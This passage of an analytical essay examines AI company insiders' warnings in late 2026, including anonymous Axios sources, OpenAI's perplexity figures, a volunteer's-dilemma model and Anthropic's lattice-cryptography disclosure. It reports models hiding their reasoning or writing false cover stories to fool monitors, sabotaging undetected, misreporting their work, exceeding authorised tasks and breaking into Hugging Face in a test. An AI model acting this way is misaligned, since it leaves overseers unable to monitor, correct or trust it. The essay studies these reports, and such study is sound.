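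The size of a warning's audience adds nothing to the evidence that it is true. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. Jan Leike's similar warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. It had fewer readers than Coxon's, but that did not make it weaker evidence.

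### Worried recruits and a shared office

Employees might raise the alarm for several reasons even if the danger were small. One is that safety jobs attract people who already think AI is dangerous, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton all had such jobs. This explanation fits Coxon less well, because he spent almost his whole career making models more capable and moved to safety research only a week before he left, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. But he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety.

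Selection could also explain Marks's observation about senior staff. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded one. Its most senior people may therefore have been the most worried from the beginning. If so, their concern is weaker evidence of what they have seen since.

People who feel fine about their work seldom say so publicly. In February 2026, during an earlier round of resignations, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at AI companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without serious damage to society. But selection also hides some alarm, because the most frightened researchers may refuse to join an AI company. Those who do join acquire shares, which give them a reason to believe everything will turn out well.

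Colleagues also influence one another, as Bellaby argues about spies. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If colleagues can lead one another to exaggerate the threat from a competitor, they can do the same with the threat from their own models. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement.

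The insiders' estimates also differ widely. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a slowdown, more than twice Turner's figure for a takeover. Hubinger said only that his estimate was more than 10 per cent. Some of them were answering slightly different questions, but if secret test results settled the matter, people with access to them should agree more closely.

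A researcher could have reached an estimate similar to Hubinger's in 2022 without seeing any unreleased models. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that year by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This rose to 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is more alarming than this comparison suggests, because it covers only ten years and the survey question had no deadline.

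A fairer test of inside knowledge would compare forecasts that employees and outside experts made by the same dates on the same questions, such as when a model will first complete a given task unaided. If the employees did consistently better, outsiders would have a reason to defer to them about the near future, but less reason to defer to them about extinction, which depends on much more than how quickly models improve.

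### Whether the warnings are publicity

Some critics say AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, which raises their valuations, and to invite regulation that would protect them from new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

The desire for publicity explains some statements better than others. Coxon's prediction that these systems will soon be able to "hack anything" could attract an investor. Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan for controlling superintelligence gives customers a reason to hesitate, regulators a reason to intervene and anyone who sues the company a statement to quote against it. A company looking for publicity would do better to claim that its technology was immensely powerful and safe in its hands. People rarely make damaging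 statements about their own side unless they believe them, so such statements deserve more weight. They deserve somewhat less weight at Anthropic than elsewhere, because frankness about danger is part of the company's reputation.

Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before they would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He kept his OpenAI shares. When a Stanford professor later asked why, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that the shares were "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

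That answer damages his moral authority more than his testimony. Coxon called OpenAI reckless in front of 100 million people and suggested a temporary ban on improving models. Someone trying to raise the value of its shares would be unlikely to do either. But the money he gave up shows only that he was sincere, and the engineer Newport remembers was wrong even though he may have been just as sincere.

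### Who should disclose a belief

Coxon's warning clearly got a reaction. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and within a week Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had said that AI development needed to slow down. It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused, because OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for a slower pace two days before the resignation. Coxon has since said that the companies' talk of slowing down is only "lip service", meant to stop their employees from leaving in large numbers. If he is right, employees have some influence over the companies because they might resign, and they would have more if they told one another openly what they believe.

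None of this is enough to show that he had a duty to speak. He had good evidence of what his colleagues believed, but it was already public that people in the industry were afraid. He could add how strongly they felt, which was hard for outsiders to verify or act on. At first he had decided only to leave. If he had done so quietly, he would have withheld something of interest to the public, but he would not have left anyone unable to protect themselves, whereas an employee who kept quiet about the Medicare portal would have.

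Coxon also had to rely on what people had told him in private. He reduced the harm by quoting colleagues without naming them, though they may still be more guarded with the next researcher who shares their office. Hubinger and Marks did not have this problem because they stated their own beliefs.

The executives whose views Coxon described therefore have the strongest obligation. They can say what they believe without revealing a trade secret or a colleague's confession, and the public relies on their statements when deciding how worried to be. An executive who privately thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction but tells reporters that the risks are manageable is misleading people, which is worse than failing to warn them. American law already requires some candour towards investors, because a company must publish a prospectus describing its risks before listing its shares. Nolan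 suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have to include existential risks in theirs.

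## The anonymous warnings of November 2026: knowledge shared by many

Jacob Coxon described what AI researchers fear under his own name. On 24 November 2026, eleven weeks after he resigned, the news site Axios published anonymous warnings. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cited more than two dozen sources, some of them outside Anthropic and OpenAI, who were familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely.

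### What the sources claimed and how the companies replied

According to the sources, the unreleased models were far more powerful than any the companies had released. In internal tests they were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones had repeatedly hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" in their chains of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them.

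Researchers had found no technical solution. Some of the sources thought they would find one, but others did not and wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating a middle course in which a company would keep its strongest models for internal use and give customers only limited access through products for science, mathematics or business. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

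An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed what the sources said about the tests.

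Anthropic's reply is also a good objection to the middle course. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI, so a model can reach outsiders even if customers never get it. Business Today reports that researchers made a similar point about internal testing and use. The middle course would also leave the public knowing less. Customers could examine GPT-4 after about seven months because OpenAI released it. If a company never releases its best model, customers will never be able to examine it.

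### How much was already public

Anyone who followed the news could already tell, without Axios, that the companies had stronger models in private. In October OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts from one of these models. Mills adds that Levent Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Anthropic's Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had not said which version he used.

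Two days before the article, OpenAI's chief scientist had published much more precise evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released measurements of the company's base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but have not yet had further training to follow instructions or solve problems. Companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The measure is log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

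L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to about 47 per cent. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, though the improvement over GPT-4's score looks modest. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

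METR published its own reading of these figures on the day the Axios article appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the calculation.

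Outsiders then argued about what the figures meant. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) replied in *gw's Shortform* that well-known events could explain most of the jump, since OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI made them almost three years apart, and that most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which the measure does not capture. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that its performance on real research work has improved far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. The published figures therefore showed that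 OpenAI's newest models predicted code much better than older ones, but not how much more they could do.

Anthropic had published less. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that the use of AI in research might account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

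The claim that models were becoming harder to monitor was not new either. On 3 September OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. On 10 November Pachocki and a team of OpenAI researchers released *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how far they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, could improve the second. The researchers called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed about six weeks earlier, was a co-author.

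OpenAI's 10 November conclusion was a forecast, but the Axios sources described models that had already deceived their monitors. If the sources were right, part of the predicted problem already existed.

The public also knew that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the company said so on 28 September. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but OpenAI found it hard to encourage that persistence without also encouraging the model to overstep its limits, according to Digital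 Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The company planned to find the cause and keep refining the model.

Jain was describing a model that had narrowly missed a standard and that her colleagues expected to improve. But some of the November sources doubted that anyone could fix the newest models. An outsider who knew only about GPT-6.1 Astra would have had no reason to suspect that they were so pessimistic.

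Even stopping at some point had support from the top of OpenAI. Pachocki proposed, with Sam Altman's endorsement, that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they had better ways to monitor their models. But according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check.

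### What was new, and why outsiders could not check it

The sources also said that the newest models had deceived monitors and resisted control in tests, that many employees had lost confidence in releasing them, and that some people wanted them never to be released. The first claim matters most, but it is the hardest to assess because in the article the sources do not name the models, describe particular tests or say how often the deception occurred.

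The warnings also omit whether testers had told the models to deceive anyone. If a model hides its reasoning when a tester asks it to, the tester learns only that it is capable of doing so. It is much more worrying if the model does this unprompted during an ordinary programming job. If a source had said that a model falsified its reasoning in 12 of 400 coding tasks without being told to, Anthropic or OpenAI could have confirmed or denied it, and an outside evaluator could have asked to see the 12 records.

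The sources may have had a good reason to be vague. A detail that only six people know identifies its source as one of those six. The three dismissals at OpenAI had shown that an employee caught up in a leak investigation could lose her job. To stay anonymous, a source has to leave out many of the facts that would make her warning easy to verify.

A reporter can partly make up for this by checking who her sources are and comparing their stories, but readers have to trust that she did it well. Mills attributes many claims to "sources", so readers cannot tell how many people made each one, or how many had seen a test themselves. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic know who did the work and how long they spent inside the company, but cannot see much of the evidence. METR's judgement still deserves more trust than an anonymous quotation, because its staff saw the records and can answer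 questions about their conclusions by name.

Members of Congress could eventually get both the names and the evidence. Representative Greg Casar wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Written questions had not been enough. In September he complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had been transparent enough about its security lapses.

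Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave action until the next year. But he and Casar are Democrats, and their party will gain the power to issue subpoenas only when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that lawmakers have promised. The entries added between 24 November and 1 December cover Nvidia, Google and suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security, but not the Axios article. The list is incomplete, since it omits Casar's demand to hear from the employees, but it suggests that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive was taking up much of lawmakers' attention. It was also unclear who would lead an inquiry. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026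 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A bill that Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass before January would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It apparently would not cover models that a company keeps entirely for its own use, which are the models the sources were worried about.

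### How many people knew

Two dozen sources are probably a small fraction of the people who knew something similar. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter asking for tools to slow development, had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. But people can sign such a letter without having used an unreleased model, so the total doesn't measure how many had seen troubling tests.

Knowledge of an internal model can spread quickly through a company. Pachocki described many of his colleagues watching OpenAI's mathematical results arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely six weeks before announcing it. Hundreds of people may know what a new model can do, though perhaps only a few dozen have read the logs of its worst behaviour.

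Someone who shares a secret with 500 colleagues may reasonably wonder why she should be the one to reveal it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N people know about a danger. One warning is enough, and it is worth b to each of them. Anyone who gives it loses c, which is less than b. Each must decide whether to warn without knowing what the others will do.

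Someone who speaks gets b − c. Someone who stays silent gets b if at least one other person speaks, and nothing otherwise. If each of the others stays silent with probability q, the chance that nobody else speaks is q^(N−1), so someone who stays silent gets b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

If everyone were certain to speak, each would do better by leaving it to the rest. If everyone were certain to stay silent, each would do better by stepping in. When all of them follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing her own strategy) is therefore one where speaking and silence are equally attractive:

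b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

Cancelling b from both sides leaves q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person stays silent with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and they all stay silent with probability q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table gives the results when speaking costs a tenth of what the warning is worth to each person.

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks | Average number who speak |
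|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 25 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2.3 |
| 1,100 | 0.2% | 10% | 2.3 |

A person who alone knew the secret would certainly speak, because b is greater than c. Sharing the secret makes a warning less likely, because each person relies more on the others, and this outweighs the larger number of possible speakers. As more people know, the chance that everyone stays silent approaches c/b, here 10 per cent, but never exceeds it as long as there are at least two people and they follow this equilibrium. Nearly all of the increase comes from the first couple of dozen people, so it makes little difference to the public whether 25 employees know or 1,100 do.

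The dilemma disappears if people know in advance whose job it is to speak. If a company's head of safety must report certain results to a regulator, and everyone trusts her to do so, the others can stay silent without leaving the public uninformed. This works only if she reports them, so her colleagues need a way to check that she has.

### How well the model fits AI employees

Diekmann's model fits the Axios article badly. If speaking costs a tenth of its benefit, the model predicts that about two people will speak, but Mills had more than two dozen sources. Even allowing for sources who did not work at the companies, the model predicts a number close to that only if speaking costs less than a ten-billionth of its benefit. Nobody who had watched OpenAI dismiss three researchers would have thought the cost was that low.

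Coxon had already warned the public in September, and Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic had supported him under their own names. The sources still gave another warning in November, evidently because they thought that earlier warnings had not achieved enough or that they had something to add.

Warning the public is also riskier for some employees than for others, although the model treats them all alike. Hubinger wrote in September that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and he was still leading alignment research at Anthropic when the Axios article appeared. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her employer could not count on the same tolerance.

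The benefit in the model is what each insider gains herself, but an insider deciding what she ought to do should also count what other people gain. If the warning is then worth a thousand times what she loses by giving it, the chance that all 25 people stay silent falls from about 9 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. An insider who cares about the public's interest therefore has much less reason to wait for a colleague. She will still hesitate if she doubts that the warning is useful.

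Pachocki's recollection of 2023 in *An Alien Mind* (2026) shows how that can happen. In the middle of that year, an OpenAI project produced the first results that made him confident the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this." OpenAI did not show the public such a model until September 2024. In Diekmann's model, two people who know of a danger almost never both stay silent. But Pachocki and his colleague had a promising result and a sense of its importance, with no obvious instruction to give anyone, so they could not easily tell what a warning would be worth.

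### When one warning is not enough

A warning about unreleased models often needs corroboration, because outsiders cannot repeat the tests behind it. Suppose an editor will publish a claim only if at least three of 25 insiders confirm it. Each insider makes a difference only if exactly two others come forward. If she expects nobody else to speak, speaking would leave her worse off and achieve nothing. Everyone staying silent is therefore an equilibrium, however valuable the warning would be.

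There can also be a much better one. If p is the chance that each insider speaks, and the cost is again a tenth of the benefit, speaking and silence are equally attractive when

276p²(1 − p)²² = 0.1

The left side is the chance that exactly two of the other 24 speak, and 276 is the number of possible pairs among them. One solution is p ≈ 0.19. Each insider is then about twice as likely to speak as when one warning was enough, and the chance that fewer than three speak is about 13 per cent. The same people, knowing the same things and with the same to lose by speaking, could reach this outcome or all stay silent, depending on what they expect of one another.

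A reporter can change those expectations by telling a hesitant source that others have already confirmed the story. A board or regulator could do it more reliably by collecting sealed statements from employees and opening them only when several describe the same problem. Nobody would then risk being the only one to come forward. Such a system would be dangerous for urgent warnings, though, because only one employee may have noticed a break-in.

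Even three confirmations may not be independent, as with Coxon and the colleagues who supported him. If 20 employees see a researcher's slide about a model that deceived its monitors, and all 20 describe it to a reporter, she can be almost certain that the slide exists. But she has learned very little about whether the researcher interpreted the test correctly, because all 20 are relying on his work. Reports from two employees who ran different tests would be better evidence of the danger.

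Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot see which of them work together, which makes it harder to judge whether they reached their views independently. The sources agreed about the problem but disagreed about whether to stop training. This is weak evidence that at least some of them had thought about it for themselves, since people repeating an office consensus would probably have agreed about both.

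### Whether each person still has the whole duty

One view is that people who know of the same danger divide the duty to warn the public. If one person alone would have the whole duty, then perhaps each of 25 has a twenty-fifth of it, which is too little to outweigh any serious risk to her career. This has some appeal as a way of sharing the burden, since it would be unfair for one engineer to lose her job while 24 colleagues who knew as much kept theirs.

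When several insiders know of a danger, each can have the whole duty to warn the public until one of them fulfils it. The people in danger need a whole warning, and they are no safer because more people fail to give one. If 25 adults on a beach see a child drowning, none of them can excuse doing nothing by claiming to be only one twenty-fifth responsible. The law treats some shared debts in a similar way. When several people are jointly and severally liable, the creditor can demand the full amount from any of them. Once one has paid, the others owe the creditor nothing, but they may owe a contribution to the person who paid. Likewise, once an insider has warned the public, her colleagues owe her their support, for example by confirming her account or helping with her legal fees.

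An employee has a good reason to stay silent if she knows that someone else has told the right people and that another message would add nothing. A defender of the divided duty could object that this view still demands too much, but it doesn't require all 500 employees to send the same warning. It requires an employee not to assume that someone else has spoken. In Diekmann's equilibrium, each of 25 people stays silent more than 90 per cent of the time, hoping that another will speak. That may be sensible for someone who risks only her own interests, but here she would be risking other people's safety, when she could often remove the risk by asking a colleague whether anyone has told the board.

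The duty to warn changes when one person's warning would not work. Suppose a man is trapped under a car that takes four people to lift. A bystander has a duty to call others over and help lift if enough of them come, but no duty to try to lift it alone. Similarly, an insider whom nobody would believe on her own should find out whether her colleagues have seen the same thing and would say so with her, if the danger is grave enough to justify the trouble.

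Acting together can also make speaking out less risky. OpenAI could dismiss three researchers in a week without much damage to its work. When more than 700 of its employees threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal, the board agreed within days to take him back. This shows that employees of an AI company have great influence when enough of them act at once. It does not show that they would unite as readily over safety, since they may have had other reasons for wanting Altman back. But if approaching a few colleagues could make a warning less risky and more likely to succeed, an insider cannot rely on De George's excuses without having tried.

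Organising has its own dangers. A company that searches phones may find the messages, and colleagues who join early may press doubters to exaggerate. The November sources could have avoided the second danger by writing down only what they had seen and stating that they disagreed about whether anyone could fix the problem. A director can ask for the test records even if the sources disagree about the future of AI.

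The sources were entitled to speak to Axios if they withheld details that would help a thief or a rival. Whether they did enough depends partly on whom else they had told, which Axios did not report. Readers could do little about models they could not use or examine. A joint statement to each company's board, to METR where its agreement with the company allowed it, or to California's attorney general would have reached people who could ask for the evidence. Employees who had seen dangerous tests would have had a strong duty to make such a statement, unless they knew that those people already had the information.

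Pachocki could act much more easily than those who warned anonymously. He published 13 of OpenAI's most closely guarded measurements under his own name, with Altman's public support, and Microsoft then reported a score for one of its own models on the same test, thezvi notes. An engineer who leaked the same chart could have expected to lose her job. Senior people with the authority to release test results without breaking a promise should therefore do so first, and their silence is not excused because hundreds of their employees know the same thing.

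## The lattice cryptography result: warning the people who can act

On 30 November 2026, six days after Axios published the anonymous warnings, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics of encryption, with results that unreleased Claude models had produced. Outsiders could check these papers without using the models, whereas they could not repeat the tests that the Axios sources described. A few cryptographers had spent two weeks checking drafts that the company had sent them, but by the time of the release millions of people had heard that AI might have broken the encryption that protects the internet.

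### What lattice cryptography protects

A browser and a bank's website need to agree on a secret key while anyone on the network can listen. Older methods, including RSA, depend on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, such as factoring very large numbers. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could solve them. Nobody has built one, but spies can copy encrypted data today and keep it until one exists. A medical record that must stay private for 40 years is already at risk if such a computer arrives in 15.

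In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements meant to resist quantum computers. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they include ML-KEM, which helps two parties establish a shared key, and ML-DSA, which creates and verifies digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

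One such problem involves equations with small errors in them. Suppose the secret is x = 2 and y = 5. Then 3x + 5y is 31 and 2x + 7y is 39, but an attacker sees only that the first is about 32 and the second about 38. If she solves for x and y using school algebra, she gets x ≈ 3.1 and y ≈ 4.5, which is wrong. With two unknowns she could try all the nearby whole numbers, but real systems have hundreds of unknowns and far too many combinations to try.

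ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which many of the equations are built from a short list of numbers by following a pattern. This pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

### What the Claude models found

One of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure. The algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. The number of steps therefore grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger, but we can't tell from this how many steps the algorithm needs at the sizes people use.

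Two hypothetical methods illustrate the difference. The older one needs 2^(n/2) steps for a problem of size n, and the newer one needs 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Size n | Steps with the older method | Steps with the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^512 |
| 2,048 | 2^1024 | 2^1331 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^1728 |
| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^4096 |

A mathematician would call the newer method faster because it takes less time at every size above a certain point, but someone attacking a system of size 256 would still choose the older one.

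Anthropic similarly said that its real algorithm is "dramatically slower" than existing ones at real-world key sizes, and that it had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). It still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, and it called the finding "a limited signal" that someone might discover weaknesses in them later. The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

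The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its own assessment the same day. It found that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. According to IT-Administrator, the new attack gains an advantage only as the structured blocks inside a scheme get larger. The two standards keep each block at size 256 and add more blocks to increase security.

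The group called the scale of the attack "galactic", and press reports disagree about the number this refers to. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack requires a quantum computer with at least "21000" qubits, the units in which such a machine stores information. The figure should be 2^1000, and it counts operations, the steps the machine must carry out. According to IT-Administrator's account of the group's statement, even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) also refers to operations and gives the minimum as a 302-digit figure, the length of 2^1000 written out.

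The misprinted figure of 21,000 qubits could have frightened a careful reader. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* cites an estimate that a machine with about 10,000 qubits could break P-256, a method in common use. Anyone who took the misprint literally would have thought the new attack needed a machine only about twice as large.

The reviewers expect others to improve the attack soon, but don't know whether it could ever become practical. They still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. They also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise told organisations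 to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

### Who knew before the public

Anthropic's staff probably knew about the lattice result well before they told anyone else. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of a common cipher earlier in 2026, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

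On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of the lattice papers to the US government and to independent cryptographers, including several future members of the review group. MIT held a workshop on lattices the next day, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. NPR reports that other researchers heard about the finding after the workshop. The public learned of it on 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic sent the drafts.

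By the end of those two weeks, people outside the company knew about the result, but the people who used the encryption still did not. In this case they lost very little by not knowing, since they had nothing to repair, and the harm came from what they heard instead.

### How a partial warning misled people

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog on 24 November that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He later added that he was nearly certain only of something far weaker. A day later he wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies had results that would break some encryption now in use, though he did not know the details. On Friday 27 November he said he had specific information that a major theoretical advance was coming and that it would not put existing systems in imminent danger.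 Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he distinguished this from rumours of more dangerous findings, and then complained that headlines on X had exaggerated his posts.

At about 3:30 a.m. New York time on Sunday, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link on X to the review group's website. The site had a list of famous cryptographers, advice on how to disclose a break in encryption and a promise of a statement soon. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that people should not treat his post as an announcement.

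Readers who suspected that Anthropic had found something were right, but many badly misjudged how serious it was. Bitcoin fell on the rumour. MeriTalk reports that two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing hours before the papers appeared. According to The Tech Portal, some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

Such rumours can also lead people to make themselves less safe. A company that heard AI had broken the new encryption might have stopped installing it and stayed with RSA, which is weaker against a quantum computer. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had warned on 20 November that uncertainty about what AI could break might drive people away from sound schemes.

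Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, tried to calm people on the Monday by writing that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as they currently work. After publication he asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". His complaint is fair. The company could have written on Sunday, without telling attackers anything useful, that it was about to publish a theoretical result on lattices, that the result threatened no system in use, and that nobody needed to do anything yet.

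Knodel (2026) draws a different lesson in *How to Respond Not if but When*: "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate." She notes the irony that a group formed to give measured advice set off the speculation by announcing that it existed. Waiting is good advice for commentators who have only a rumour to pass on, but less so for a company whose employee has just started the rumour and whose reviewers already know it is exaggerated.

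### What a useful warning states

Someone who hears a warning needs to know what the danger is, how large it is, who is affected and what they should do. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning that gave only some of this information. It told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) notes that the agency named no company or algorithm.

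This was apparently a separate discovery. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new and valid, concerned other algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). NPR had written on 1 December that the fears about encryption "proved unfounded", which was right about the lattice papers but too hasty about encryption in general.

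| Warning | The danger | Its size | Who is affected | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's post, 27 November | A theoretical advance in breaking codes | No imminent danger to existing systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| Weis's link, 29 November | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic and the review group, 30 November | A new quantum attack on structured lattices | Far beyond any foreseeable machine | Users of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, if the attack improves greatly | Keep moving to the new standards and make algorithms easy to replace |
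| NSA, 2 December | Discoveries that weaken some encryption in use | Unclear | Operators of national security systems, though the algorithm is secret | List where they use encryption and replace it, starting now |

The NSA's instructions were specific enough to follow, but its statements about the size of the danger were confusing. It described a "significant threat" in its own release, but the same day it signed a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC advised organisations with valuable data to finish their most important changes by the start of 2031, and most others to take a measured approach. A hospital's technical staff could reasonably wonder whether to cancel other work this week or budget for the change next year.

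Insiders also have reassuring knowledge that outsiders lack. If a powerful model has failed to break ML-KEM after months of attempts, that is evidence for the algorithm's strength, but only people who know about the attempts can use it. Peikert and the review group therefore asked AI companies to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the group also asked how much effort went into each.

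### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have long had to decide whom to tell about a flaw before everyone knows. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can repair or assess the flaw first, and the public after an agreed interval. With a flaw in software, it normally goes like this:

1. The finder privately sends the software's maker a description of the flaw, with enough evidence to reproduce it.
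2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and works out which versions and customers it affects.
3. They agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days away.
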